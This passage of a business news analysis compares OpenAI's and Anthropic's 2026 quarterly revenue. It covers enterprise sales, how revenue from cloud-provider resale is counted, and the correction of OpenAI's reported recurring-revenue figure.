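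GPT-5.5 may still have contributed to the third quarter. A large company that tested it in May might not have signed a contract until July, and it was not generally available to Amazon's customers until June. But The Information credits the rebound to demand for OpenAI's "more recent models" and enterprise products. Friar cited coding and cybersecurity products and Dots, OpenAI's agent platform for companies. According to CNBC's figures, enterprise revenue rose 32% in July, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and the new desktop application.

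OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar it took in, based on the adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic spent about 85 cents on its own adjusted measure. The two companies may adjust their figures differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### The gap in business revenue

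MediaPost reported that enterprise customers supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue. If that share still held in the third quarter, those customers paid Anthropic about $13.6 billion. OpenAI's enterprise customers paid about $5.0 billion.

| Revenue from businesses | Anthropic | OpenAI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $9.2 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.7 billion | 3.7 |
| Third quarter | $13.6 billion | $5.0 billion | $8.6 billion | 2.7 |

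OpenAI was catching up in relative terms while falling further behind in dollars. Both descriptions are accurate, and a headline could use either.

### Full price or own part

These comparisons depend on how each company counts sales through cloud providers. Suppose a customer buys $100 of tokens through a cloud provider, which keeps $16 and passes on $84. The AI company can record $100 as revenue and $16 as a cost, or it can record only the $84 as revenue.

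| | Full price | Own part |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cloud provider's cut, recorded as a cost | $16 | None |
| Left for the AI company | $84 | $84 |

The AI company ends up with the same money either way, but the first method makes its revenue look 19% larger. The gap grows with the provider's cut. If the provider kept $80, the same sale would count as $100 under the first method and $20 under the second.

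Anthropic records the full price of sales through cloud providers, because it treats the providers as distributors of its own product. OpenAI records only its share of some partners' sales. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that either method is acceptable if a company applies it consistently. The companies' growth rates are therefore safer to compare than their revenue totals.

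Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, Mills corrected the figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), and OpenAI later gave its investors the same number. Technology shares fell on 8 October, partly because investors were trying to put OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on the same basis. According to Bloomberg, they concluded that they didn't have enough information to do so accurately.

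A rough conversion is still possible. A September headline from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 put the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon and Google at 47%, and their cut at 16 cents per dollar. If the cut applies only to those sales, it came to

$16.96 billion × 0.47 × 0.16 = $1.3 billion

in the third quarter. Subtracting all of it from Anthropic's business revenue leaves $12.3 billion, about 2.5 times OpenAI's. If the 16 cents applies to every dollar of Anthropic's revenue, the remainder is $10.9 billion, or 2.2 times OpenAI's. The counting method makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is, but it does not create the lead.

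Since 27 April, Microsoft has not had to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's models, so those sales may add nothing to OpenAI's revenue. Customers therefore spend more on OpenAI's models than the company's accounts show. But to close the gap at full prices, Microsoft would have had to sell $8.6 billion of OpenAI's models in the third quarter, more than the roughly $8.0 billion of Claude sold through Amazon and Google together.

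Friar said she had learned from Anthropic's success how powerful selling through cloud providers was. She said the Microsoft contract had held OpenAI back, and she expected sales through other clouds to help considerably in 2027. As those sales grow, the difference in counting will affect OpenAI's reported revenue more.

OpenAI's claim in the spring that it would take in more than Anthropic over 2026 now looks wrong, whether or not Anthropic's revenue includes the cloud providers' cut. In October, OpenAI expected about $35 billion for the year. Anthropic had recorded $33.2 billion by the end of September, and at its third-quarter pace it would have passed $35 billion about ten days later, or in late October if the cloud providers' estimated cut is excluded.
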